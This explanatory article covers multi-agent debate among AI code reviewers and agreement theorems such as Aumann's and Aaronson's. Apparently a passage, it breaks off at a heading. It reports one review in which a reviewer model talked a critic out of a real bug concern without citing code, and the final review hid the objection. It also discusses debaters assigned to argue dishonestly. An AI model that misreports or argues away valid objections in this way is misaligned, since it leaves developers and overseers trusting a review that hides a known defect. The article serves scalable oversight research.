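# What It Means When AI Reviewers Debate and Fail to Agree

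## How AI reviewers debate and how a debate can end

An AI review panel is two or more AI models that assess the same item, such as an answer to a question, a scientific paper or a change to a computer program. The models are usually large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest panel, each model gives a verdict and someone counts the votes. In a debate, the models also read and respond to one another's verdicts and reasons, often over several rounds. The overseer is the person or body that must then use the result to decide whether to merge the code, publish the paper or send the answer.

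*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of debate between models. Some researchers use debate to get better answers, with models exchanging and revising their responses until the joint output improves. Others use it for oversight, where a judge who could not produce or check an answer alone listens to competing arguments about it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate between AI agents. The studies also disagree on whether the debaters have to reach a consensus.

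### A code change under review

Suppose a programmer rewrites the part of a shop's software that retries failed payments, and five models review the change to decide whether it is correct.

In the first round, each reviewer reads the code and gives a verdict with reasons before seeing anyone else's. Suppose four reviewers approve, but the fifth objects that if the bank replies slowly, the new code will send the payment again and charge the customer twice.

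In the exchange rounds that follow, each reviewer sees what the other four concluded and decides again. Designs differ in how much they pass on. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged short programs, and each saw its six peers' verdicts with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, unsigned and in random order. A working tool described in Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* (2026) sends a code change to several companies' models and, in its debate mode, gives every model an anonymous summary of the previous round. Its developer left out the names so that models would respond to an argument rather than to which model made it. Designs also differ in speaking order. Motger and colleagues found that all the models answer at once in 47.0% of debate designs and take turns in 42.4%. When models take turns, the early speakers can anchor the later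 ones.

A debate also needs a stopping rule. Usually it stops when the reviewers agree or reach a cap on rounds, whichever comes first. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) pairs one reviewer with one critic, who exchange text about a fixed piece of code until their review is consistent, for at most five rounds. The Star Chamber's developer learned the need for a stopping rule when an early version of the tool reviewed its own code and all three models on the panel reported that debate mode could loop forever if they disagreed. *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, advises programmers to limit the rounds and then either converge with evidence or escalate to a human. The slides also list as a common misunderstanding the idea that a review should continue until the reviewer approves, which would make approval the only possible result.

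The last step is to turn the reviewers' positions into a decision. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues classified, 52.3% leave the decision to the debaters collectively and 39.1% give it to a judge, a separate model that reads the debate and decides. Another 4.0% try for agreement first and use a judge only after a tie or deadlock. Among the designs that specify how to compute the final answer, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus. The judge can also be a human. In the Star Chamber, the panel only advises the developer, who makes the decision.

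A majority vote after the first round would approve the payment code by four to one. Debate might do better if the one reviewer who noticed the double charge convinces the other four, but the four might also persuade that reviewer to drop the objection.

### Who may change sides

Whether a final disagreement carries any information depends first of all on whether the debaters were free to end it.

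In a peer debate, each model answers independently, then receives the others' answers and a request to update its own, and this exchange repeats. The format goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds of debate. One of its examples is a school problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total number of gems is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One copy's first answer was correct, while another's was 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange it answered 595.

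If the cap on rounds had stopped that debate one exchange earlier, it would have ended in disagreement, with the same models, the same question and the same text up to that point. Du and colleagues noted that nothing guarantees convergence in general, although their models nearly always converged. They also noted that they could prolong a debate by rewording the prompt so that each model gave more weight to its own solution.

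In a fixed-side debate, each debater must defend an assigned answer before a judge and cannot switch. The format descends from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. In the proposed game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The hope that this will work depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim the paper leaves to experiment.

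In the original game, both agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage that neither agent has to lie. However, an agent that abandons its answer midway loses, so the rules discourage the revision that peer debate depends on. In their experiments, the researchers instead assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead agents to it.

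Later experiments mostly kept the fixed roles. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters opposite answers to a two-option question. They also tried an "open" debate, in which one debater argues for its own answer and its opponent argues for the other. The first debater's choice reveals something about its view, but the disagreement doesn't, because the opponent would have opposed either answer.

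In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rule on the same 620 expert-level questions, which two models had independently answered differently. When each model had to defend its initial answer, every debate ended in disagreement, by definition. When the models could adopt each other's answers, over at most five turns, both pairs of models tested reached consensus in at least 96% of cases. The initial disagreement was real in both conditions, but the final disagreement in the fixed-side condition was produced by the rules, so an overseer would be wrong to take it as a sign that a question is hard. The overseer can still use the arguments from such a debate, but their value depends on how accurately the judge decides between them.

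### Four endings

Someone who knows the right answer can sort the outcomes of a peer debate into four types. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) lists all four, and Jiang and colleagues use three of them under other names.

| Ending | Yao and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | positive agreement | truth-consensus |
| Wrong consensus | negative agreement | agreement trap |
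| Standing disagreement, at least one reviewer right | positive disagreement | disagreement collapse |
| Standing disagreement, no reviewer right | negative disagreement | cannot occur in their set-up |

Suppose the double charge in the payment code example is a real bug. The panel reaches a correct consensus if the four approving reviewers look again, see the problem and reject the change, but a wrong one if the dissenter gives way.

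Qiu and Gill describe an actual review that ended in a wrong consensus. The reviewer approved a change, but the critic raised a concern about a bug, which the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident, general argument about the file that cited no line of code, and the critic withdrew the concern. The final review mentioned neither the bug nor the objection, so a developer reading it would have seen two models in agreement.

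If the dissenter instead holds out until the cap on rounds, the debate ends in a standing disagreement with one reviewer right. The last ending, in which the reviewers disagree and all are wrong, requires more than two possible answers. When the verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect", at least one reviewer on a split panel must be right. But an overseer may also ask the panel to name the defect, and then one reviewer can blame a rounding error and another a missing time limit while all of them miss the double charge. Jiang and colleagues ruled this ending out by keeping only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right and letting a model only keep its answer or take the other's.

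Two papers define "disagreement collapse" differently, so their collapse rates cannot be compared. Yao and colleagues apply the term to any debate that starts with a split and at least one right answer but fails to reach correct consensus, whether the dissenter gives way or holds out. Jiang and colleagues apply it only to debates that are still split at the end, and they class a dissenter's giving way as an agreement trap. Neither definition matches the ordinary meaning of the words, which suggest a disagreement that disappears. The terms "wrong consensus" and "standing disagreement" avoid the confusion.

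### What the overseer can infer

The overseer uses a panel because they do not know the right answer. They can therefore sort the four endings into only two groups, agreement and disagreement. For example, the log entry is the same whether the reviewers reach a correct consensus on the payment code or a wrong one.

So the useful question is a comparison. How much more often does this ending occur when the panel's answer is wrong than when it is right? Statisticians express the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

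likelihood ratio = (probability of the ending when the answer is wrong) ÷ (probability of the ending when the answer is right)

The "panel's answer" is whatever the panel would hand over, such as the majority verdict, so even a split panel has one. To get the odds that this answer is wrong after seeing how the debate ended, the overseer multiplies the odds from before by this ratio. A ratio above 1 should raise the overseer's suspicion, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. Disagreement in a fixed-side debate has a ratio of exactly 1 because it occurs in every case, whether the panel's answer is right or wrong.

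Suppose, as an invented example, that the panel's answer is wrong in 10% of cases, so the odds of error are 1:9. In the first round, the panel is unanimous 80% of the time when its answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Dividing the rate for wrong answers by the rate for right answers gives a ratio of 0.75 for unanimity (60 ÷ 80) and 2 for a split (40 ÷ 20). A split therefore doubles the odds of error to 2:9, a 2 in 11 chance that the answer is wrong.

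Suppose the reviewers then debate, and the debate doesn't change the panel's answers but makes the reviewers more likely to agree, so that they are unanimous in 99% of the cases the panel gets right and 97% of those it gets wrong. For 1,000 reviews, 900 of them right and 100 wrong, the results before and after the debate compare as follows.

| Ending | Right answers | Wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error |
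|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, unanimous | 720 | 60 | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| First round, split | 180 | 40 | 2 | 18.2% |
| After debate, unanimous | 891 | 97 | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| After debate, split | 9 | 3 | 3 | 25% |

Before the debate, unanimity lowers the chance of error from 10% to 7.7%. After the debate, unanimity lowers it only to 9.8%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. Yet the log looks far better, with 988 unanimous reviews instead of 780.

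After debate, disagreement is a stronger warning, since 25% of split cases contain errors, but it is also very rare. If an overseer sends every split case to a human who always spots errors, the first-round votes would send 220 cases to the human and catch 40 of the 100 errors. The votes after debate would send 12 cases and catch 3. The panel is unanimous on the other 97 errors, so no human reviews them.

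The percentages are made up, but Shu's panel showed the same pattern. One exchange raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Votes can mislead even when reviewers cast them without seeing each other's, because models tend to be wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calls unanimous agreement on such panels "far less diagnostic than it appears".

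To measure the ratio, an overseer needs a record of past reviews by the same procedure, with the right answers established in some other way. A single debate is not enough, however carefully argued. Shu established the right answers by running each program against a full set of tests, and a software company could look at which approved changes later turned out to be faulty. The record applies only to the procedure that produced it. An overseer who measured 7.7% on first-round votes and then added a debate would have to measure again, because unanimity would now mean something different and the debate might have changed the 10% itself by correcting some of the panel's errors or adding new ones.

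## Why ideal reasoners with a common prior cannot stay in disagreement

Game theorists have shown that two people who reason perfectly and start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once they have traded opinions for long enough. So when a real panel still disagrees at the end of a debate, at least one of the conditions behind that result has failed, and an overseer can try to find out which.

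Perfect reasoning here means Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be. When a Bayesian learns a fact, they discard the possibilities it excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1 again. Two Bayesians have a common prior if they held the same probabilities before either received any private information.

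### Nine lines of code

Suppose exactly one of nine lines in the shop's payment code contains a bug, and both reviewers consider every line equally likely to contain it. Lines 3 and 4 control the retry timer, and the overseer wants to know whether the bug is in the timer. Reviewer A has run a test that shows whether the bug is in lines 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Reviewer B has run one that shows whether it is in lines 1–4, lines 5–8 or line 9. Each knows what the other's test does but hasn't seen its result. The bug is actually in line 1.

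In the vocabulary of the theorem, each line is a state, "the bug is in the timer" is the event {3,4}, and each test gives its reviewer an information partition. The partition divides the states into cells, and the reviewer learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. The reviewer's posterior is the probability of the event given that cell:

posterior = (prior probability of the states in both the cell and the event) ÷ (prior probability of the cell)

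A's cell is {1,2,3}. One of those three lines belongs to the timer, so A's posterior is 1/3. B's cell is {1,2,3,4}. Two of those four lines belong to the timer, so B's posterior is 1/2. Neither has made a mistake. They have different evidence, so they should disagree in the first round.

A and B already know each other's probabilities. All of A's candidate lines fall in B's first cell, so A can work out that B's probability is 1/2. B can't tell whether A's test pointed to lines 1–3 or 4–6, but A's probability would be 1/3 either way. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses a four-state case with the same two probabilities to show that people with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still differ.

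A and B lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. B thinks the bug might be in line 4. If it were, A's cell would be {4,5,6}, and A would not know whether B's figure was 1/2 or 0. So B can't be sure that A knows B's figure, as common knowledge would require.

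We can find out what is common knowledge mechanically. We start with the true state and add every state that A considers possible. We then add every state that B would consider possible in any of those, and keep alternating between A and B until the set stops growing. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the final set. If we start from line 1, A's cell adds lines 2 and 3, B's adds 4, A's adds 5 and 6, B's adds 7 and 8, and A's adds 9. The only common knowledge at this point is therefore what was true of all nine lines from the outset.

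### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the set that the collecting procedure ends with. C consists of whole cells of A's partition. If A's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value, a, in every one of those cells, which means that the event takes up a fraction a of each cell. It must then take up a fraction a of C as a whole. In symbols, where p is the prior, E the event and C₁, C₂ and so on are A's cells:

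p(E ∩ Cⱼ) = a × p(Cⱼ) for every cell, and adding up the cells gives p(E ∩ C) = a × p(C)

So a is the probability of the event given C. C also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same sum shows that B's posterior, b, is the probability of the event given C. Hence a = b. The last step depends on both sums using the same p, which is the common prior. If B had started from different probabilities, b would be a different average over the same set and could differ from a.

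Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. The result is surprising because it holds even if the two people rely on quite different evidence and never describe any of it to each other.

### From a theorem to a conversation

The theorem leaves open how posteriors become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that it is enough for the two parties to take turns announcing their current posteriors. After each announcement, the listener keeps only the states in which the speaker would have announced that number. If the partitions are finite, the two always end with the same posterior.

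In the nine-line case the announcements run 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3.

| Announcement | Lines it excludes | Reason | Lines the listener still considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | A would have announced 0 | B: 1–4 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | B would have announced 0 | A: 1–3 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | A would have announced 1 | B: 1–3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | | A: 1–3 |

When A repeats 1/3 in the third announcement, B learns that the bug isn't in line 4. If it were, A's test would have pointed to lines 4–6, B's announcement of 1/2 would have ruled out lines 5 and 6, and A would now be certain that the timer was at fault. B therefore lowers its probability to 1/3.

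An overseer reading this log would see A state a figure, B object, A repeat the figure with no new argument, and B give way. It looks like caving in. Yet B had an excellent reason to move, and nothing in the log distinguishes the two explanations. The agreement doesn't settle the question either. The bug is not in the timer, and the reviewers have agreed on a one-in-three chance that it is, which is the best they can do with two tests. (Here they would have reached the same figure by pooling their results, but that isn't guaranteed.)

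The process must end because there are finitely many states to exclude. Once the announcements exclude no more states, everyone can predict them, so the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

One exchange of posteriors may also not be enough because different evidence can produce the same posterior. Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. One person tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Another tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. If each knows that the other made a single toss, both move to 1/2. But three heads and a tail would also give 2/3, and one head and three tails would also give 1/3. When neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may stay closer to their own estimate, and they need further announcements to reach agreement.

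Agreement can take many further announcements. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) later proved that almost any finite sequence of announcements could open a conversation between perfect Bayesians. In one example, the parties agree on 1/4 for four turns and then both jump to 3/4. But if one party announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

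So if neither reviewer claimed to be certain, an overseer can't prove from a log of their probabilities, however strange, that they reasoned badly. Verdicts without probabilities are even harder to interpret, since "incorrect" might mean the reviewer was certain or only 60% confident.

### How long a standoff can last

A long standoff is possible but unlikely, and a result about single replies helps show why. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if two Bayesians have a common prior, neither can publicly foresee the direction in which the other will next disagree. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers 90%. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, points out that Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below, rather than a polite move to 10% or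 15%. The same is true in the nine-line case. After A's first 1/3, six lines remain. B would reply 1/2 on four of them and 0 on the other two, and the average is 1/3.

Aaronson used this property to bound the length of the conversation. Two Bayesians with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. He tracked the average squared estimate over all the states in the prior. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and replies, the average square of his estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between them. (In the nine-line case, the average square is 2/27 for A's first announcement and 3/27 for B's reply, and the average squared gap is 1/27.) As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, every message raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average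 square can't exceed 1, and the gap can stay that large for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

To be within 0.25 with 75% probability takes at most 64 messages. To be within 0.1 with 90% probability takes at most 1,000.

The bound on the number of messages does not depend on how much each party knows, because it counts changes in the estimate rather than facts exchanged. It is the same for reviewers of a million-line program as for reviewers of nine lines. The messages can also be very short. Aaronson showed that a bound of the same order holds if each party says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imaginary outsider who has heard only the conversation. With more than two parties, the number of messages grows, roughly in proportion to the size of the panel if everyone hears everyone. This makes a long standoff informative, since among ideal reasoners it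 cannot be the result of having too much to discuss or too little room to discuss it.

The longer a standoff lasts, the stronger the evidence that some condition has failed. Aaronson's sum implies that the chance of two ideal reviewers staying more than ε apart through T replies is at most 1/(Tε²). If the gap is more than 0.5, with one reviewer near 0.9 and the other near 0.2, for example, ideal reviewers would maintain it through ten replies at most 40% of the time, and through forty replies at most 10% of the time. If reviewers who violate the conditions always maintain the gap, a standoff of ten replies multiplies the odds that some condition has failed by at least 2.5, and one of forty replies by at least 10. Two reviewers produce about ten replies in five rounds, so a standoff that lasts until a typical cap gives the overseer only weak evidence.

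Aaronson measures these probabilities by the shared prior, so the result guarantees only that both parties expect to agree when they start talking. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, standoffs could be much more common than they expect. The parties need only a few messages, but working out what to put in them is hard. Aaronson gave a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power whose running time does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, so a lack of computing power can still explain a failure to agree.

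### Four explanations for a standing disagreement

The theorem can be used to diagnose disagreement, because it implies that if two reviewers have had time to converge and have not, at least one row of this table applies.

| Explanation | How it could arise on a panel | What the overseer can try |
|---|---|---|
| The posteriors are not common knowledge | The debate stops before the reviewers read each other's latest answers | Run another exchange |
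| Someone's reports are dishonest | The instructions assign a reviewer a side, or reward it for winning | Read the instructions and ask for a private estimate |
| Someone updates badly | A reviewer sees a failing test and doesn't move | Compare replies across many past debates |
| The priors differ | One reviewer expects most retry code to be faulty and another doesn't | Ask for estimates before anyone reads the code |

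Lack of common knowledge is the easiest explanation to rule out and probably the easiest to overlook. Shu's panel stopped after one exchange, so no model read the others' second answers. Perfect Bayesians could have still disagreed at that point. A and B would have, since they are still at 1/3 and 1/2 after a single simultaneous exchange. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that human conversations often reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. A cap on rounds makes that point harder to reach.

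A report is "dishonest" if it isn't the reviewer's real estimate, whatever the motive. Aumann's condition is that the two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, so distrust breaks it just as deceit does. Aaronson's list of reasons for disagreement includes people who defend opinions for sport, as high-school debaters do. A fixed-side debate requires reviewers to argue this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to its disagreements. Misreporting can also hide a disagreement, if a reviewer announces the majority's answer without changing its own estimate.

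Hanson's result suggests a test for faulty updating that doesn't require the debate to finish. The test averages the difference between each reply and the figure it answers over many logged debates. For ideal reviewers whose shared prior fits the cases, the average should be about zero. If B's replies keep landing on B's original side of A's figure, then either B is giving A's opinion too little weight or the two have different priors, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Aumann thought that people who respect each other might still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) formalizes this idea for agents who want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power, and who agree that their estimates pass some simple consistency checks. Such agents can knowingly disagree about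 a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. Roughly, they are arguing about who makes more mistakes, which no amount of evidence about the code will settle.

The list is incomplete, because Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior and correct updating, as Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. The parties must also have common knowledge of which prior they share, that both update correctly, that neither updates on anything false, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman gives six cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly on true information, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, yet disagree because one of these further assumptions fails. A flawless reviewer may therefore keep disagreeing with a flawless colleague because it cannot rule out that the colleague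 was misled. The overseer should read each row of the table as covering reviewers' doubts about whether a failure occurred, as well as actual failures. Such doubts are plausible on a panel of models from several companies.

### Are disagreements honest?

Differing priors are the hardest explanation to deal with, because further evidence will not remove them. It is also unclear whether they are a fault. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the literature and finds that the common prior makes a big difference to Aumann's result, but most of his other assumptions can be loosened without much effect. The parties need only be mutually aware that one estimate is at least as high as the other. They need not be certain that they heard each other correctly, because a small chance of misunderstanding permits only a small difference of opinion. They may even have many internal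 biases, provided that each has a "rational core" that treats its own impressions as data to correct, as a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

Cowen and Hanson asked whether people who disagree live up to their own standards, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody is lying, when it comes mainly from disputants who systematically break the rules of rationality that they profess and hold others to.

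Cowen and Hanson argue that most human disagreements fail this test. People tend to assume that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. This assumption can sustain any number of disputes because it gives each side a standing reason to discount the other. Yet people readily criticize self-serving beliefs in others, such as a school administrator who favors their own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson infer that people disapprove of self-favoring priors but hold them anyway.

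They also give reasons why such priors are hard to defend. How likely John is to be right may depend on his eyesight, training or intelligence, but it shouldn't depend on which of the two people in the dispute one happens to be. And if John thinks nature was equally likely to have given him Mary's prior and Mary his, he has little reason to prefer the one he got.

Aaronson disagrees. Before working on the problem, Aaronson would have said either that limits on communication and computation change everything, or that a disagreement lasts only when someone is lying, reasoning badly or not trying to find the truth. The bound undermined the first answer, and Aaronson came to reject the second as well, concluding that the common prior is itself a bad idealization. Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it. On this view, having different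 priors is part of what makes Alice and Bob two people. Aaronson denies that there is exactly one rational prior, but does not claim that every prior is rational.

The argument depends on whether a reasoner needs a justification for keeping its own starting point. Cowen and Hanson argue that people accept this need, inferring their standards from everyday criticism, though they admit that some of the "stylized facts" they rely on may be wrong. Still, their test applies to reviewers better than the metaphysics does. A reviewer has a reason to stand firm if it has a better record than its colleagues, but not merely because the verdict is its own. An overseer can check whether a reviewer is favoring its own verdict by showing it the same verdict under another name.

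### Calibration in place of a common prior

Whether or not priors ought to be common, an overseer cannot inspect them. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that can be checked in records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about a patient. They exchange predictions until they are within ε of each other, then learn the outcome and move on to the next case.

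The condition is conversation calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Conversation calibration requires this separately for each round and for each figure the other party has just announced. Suppose reviewer B says that a code change has a 40% chance of being faulty, and reviewer A answers 70%. Across all conversations where they give those figures in that round, 70% of the changes should turn out faulty. A doesn't have to account for the rest of the conversation, and neither reviewer needs a prior.

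If both parties meet the condition over enough cases, then in all but a fraction δ of them their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's formula again, and a similar calculation explains it. In the cases where A answered 40% with 70% and was calibrated, replacing 0.4 with 0.7 lowers the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09. Closing any gap larger than ε in this way lowers the error by more than ε². Squared error can't fall below zero, so the reviewers can't keep finding such gaps indefinitely. This kind of agreement is worth having because the final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, and the gain grows with the length of the conversation. On Shu's panel, by contrast, unanimity more than doubled but accuracy barely changed.

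Bayesians with a correct common prior satisfy the condition automatically, so it is strictly weaker than what Aaronson assumed. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The parties can also exchange recommended actions, such as "merge" and "reject", instead of probabilities. They then count as agreeing when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own, which takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. A panel of n reviewers needs up to 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, provided that one reviewer is calibrated with respect to each of the others and each of them is calibrated with respect to that reviewer.

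For an overseer this is the most usable of the agreement theorems. If too many reviews are still split after the allotted rounds, at least one reviewer isn't conversation-calibrated, and the overseer can use the log to find out which one and after which announcements. This requires someone to check whether each change was faulty, and enough cases to fill every combination of round, announcement and reply. The guarantee applies to a share of cases rather than any particular one, so the overseer can't use it to interpret a single deadlock. Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework might help explain debates between language models, but they note that those debates run in ordinary language, with no formal calibration conditions on the debaters.

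### What it costs to start from different priors

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, kept the Bayesian reasoners and dropped the common prior. The setting has N agents, human or artificial, who must agree on M objectives, each with at most D possible states. They agree on everything, within ε and with an overall probability of failure of δ, after a number of messages of order

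MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior. Each message that surprises an agent refines what that agent knows, and after enough refinements the agents' opinions are compatible with some single prior, even though none of them began with it. The agents then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's protocol, which accounts for the second term. Aaronson's Alice might object to adopting a prior she didn't start with.

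With two agents and one objective, the expression reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. A review that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a program has 2²⁰ possible states, slightly more than a million, and the bound on messages rises in proportion. The size of the problem can therefore explain a failure to agree when the agents lack a common prior, though it could not when they shared one.

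Adding reviewers raises the bound too. Going from two to five multiplies the first term by about 6 and the second by about 610, although the second figure allows for agents who can pass messages only around a ring. These are upper limits, and a real panel might do far better. But Nayebi also constructed problems that no method can solve with fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits, so some growth with the number of agents and objectives is unavoidable in the worst case. These results assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and know how each other's information is structured. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, the resources required in Nayebi's analysis grow exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

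An overseer who suspects that reviewers start from different priors should therefore expect short debates on broad questions to end without agreement, even if every reviewer reasons well. More rounds are unlikely to help much, but a narrower question might, because it reduces both M and D. The question "Is this change correct?" covers every way payment code can fail. "If the bank takes 30 seconds to reply, does the code charge the customer twice?" has far fewer states, and a reviewer can settle it by running the code.

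## When agreement leaves information unshared

By the agreement theorem, ideal reviewers who keep exchanging probabilities end up with the same one, but that probability may not reflect much of what they know. Two such reviewers can state the same probability at the start and never change it, even when their combined evidence would settle the question.

### Two coins and two files

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and they want to know whether the coins differ. Alice sees heads. Bob is equally likely to have heads or tails, so she says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason. Each would have said 50% however their own coin had landed, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If they had told each other "heads" or "tails", both would know whether the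 coins differ.

The same thing can happen in code review. Suppose a change to the shop's software touches two files, and Reviewer A reads only one while Reviewer B reads only the other. Each file labels its messages to the bank with a digit from 0 to 9, all equally likely. Any digit is harmless on its own, but if both files use the same one, the bank mistakes refunds for payments. Both reviewers see a 7, put the chance of a clash at 10%, and approve. More rounds of exchanging probabilities wouldn't help, because each reviewer would say 10% whatever digit they had read. Unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 here, since it occurs whether or not the change is faulty.

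This is a false consensus because the reviewers agree although their combined information would support a different estimate. A false consensus can still lead to the correct decision. Nine times out of ten the digits differ and approval is correct, but the two digits together would have supported an estimate of 0% rather than 10%. Reviewers who read the same code can also reach a false consensus if each notices a different half of the problem.

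In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave language models a similar task. One model received a customer's order, including the connector type, and another received the product's specifications. When a Bayesian formula combined their probabilities of a match, the result was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a final model, it was right in all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better reasoning by those two would not have made the formula as accurate as forwarding the specifications.

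### Substitutes and complements

Kong and Schoenebeck call pieces of evidence substitutes if they are independent given the outcome. For example, two reviewers might each run an unreliable test for the same bug, with separate random errors. Once we know whether the bug is there, we learn nothing about one result from the other. Pieces of evidence are complements if they are independent before we know the outcome. The two coins are complements because we learn nothing about one from the other until we know that they differ, and then seeing one reveals the other. Much real evidence fits neither definition exactly.

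When pieces of evidence are substitutes, parties who nearly agree have pooled nearly all of their information. The theorem measures evidence by its mutual information with the outcome, which is the average number of bits by which learning the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Each coin alone provides 0 bits, and the pair provides 1 bit.

Suppose n reviewers hold private evidence that consists of substitutes, and they talk until each one's evidence would add at most ε bits for someone who has read the whole conversation. Then all their private evidence together would add at most nε bits. For example, if five reviewers could each add at most 0.01 bits, together they could add at most 0.05 bits.

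The proof rests on an identity. If X and Y are two reviewers' evidence, W is the outcome, I stands for mutual information and the bar means "given", then

I(Y;W) − I(Y;W | X) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | W)

The left side is how much less Y is worth to someone who already knows X. For substitutes the last term is zero, and mutual information is never negative, so knowing X never makes Y worth more. The value of the pair, I(X;W) + I(Y;W | X), is therefore at most the sum of the separate values. The same argument extends to n reviewers.

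The conversation so far, H, doesn't upset this. Each announcement depends only on the speaker's own evidence and on earlier announcements, so it narrows down what that speaker saw without creating a link to what the others saw. The evidence is still independent given the outcome, and so

missing information = I(X₁, …, Xₙ; W | H) ≤ I(X₁;W | H) + … + I(Xₙ;W | H) ≤ nε

For complements, I(X;Y) is zero instead and the inequality reverses, so Y is at least as informative after X as before. In the two-file example, neither digit is informative alone, so ε is 0, but the panel is still missing about 0.47 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty.

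When ideal reviewers hold substitutes, they need to state their probabilities only once. Chu and Shen confirmed this with three models that each read a sensor with 70% reliability. Combining their probabilities gave the exact pooled answer for all 32 patterns of observations. When reviewers hold complements, such as evidence of a fault that spans two files, even a long exchange of probabilities can be useless. An overseer worried about such faults should have reviewers report what they saw as well as how confident they are.

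### How close is close enough?

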